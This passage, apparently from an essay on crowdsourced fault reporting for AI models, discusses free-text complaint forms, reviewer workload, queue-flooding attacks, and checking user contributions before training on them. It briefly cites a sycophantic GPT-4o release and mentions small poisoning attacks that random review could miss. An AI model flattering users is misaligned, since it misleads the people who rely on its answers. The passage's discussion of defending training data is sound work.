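Users can also report faults that no one has thought to test for. *The training–discovery paradox* examined 206 confirmed discoveries by volunteers on eBird, iNaturalist and Zooniverse. Some were outside what the projects were looking for, such as Hanny's Voorwerp, a strange glowing object that a volunteer noticed in Galaxy Zoo. A complaint form that offers only a fixed list of options could miss unexpected faults, so it needs a space for free text. Fraisl and colleagues suggest a more organized version,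 in which members of the public report biased answers from AI systems, much as trained volunteers already flag bias in news articles for the Public Editor project.

Staff time is the main limit. If fixing a fault takes 50 new examples and each takes five minutes to write, fixing 100 faults a month takes about 417 hours. A large company has enough staff for that, but probably not for 10,000 faults a month. An attacker could also flood the queue with false reports so that staff take longer to investigate real ones. And a company can overrule its trusted staff, as OpenAI did when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts.

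The best way to use a contribution depends on whether the developer can check it without relying on the person who sent it. Developers can reasonably train directly on code that passes independent tests and a security scan, if they limit how much each account can contribute. They can train on factual corrections after someone has checked the claim. Feedback on personal advice is safer to use for finding faults than for direct training, because approval is a poor measure of whether the advice was good.

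A developer can test these boundaries with its own data. Suppose staff independently review 500 random contributions of each kind and confirm 98% of the tested code edits but only 70% of the medical corrections. The developer could then train directly on the tested code edits and keep sending the medical corrections to reviewers. It would have to repeat the comparison as its users and models changed. It would also have to keep the limits on accounts, because a random sample of 500 would probably miss a small attack.
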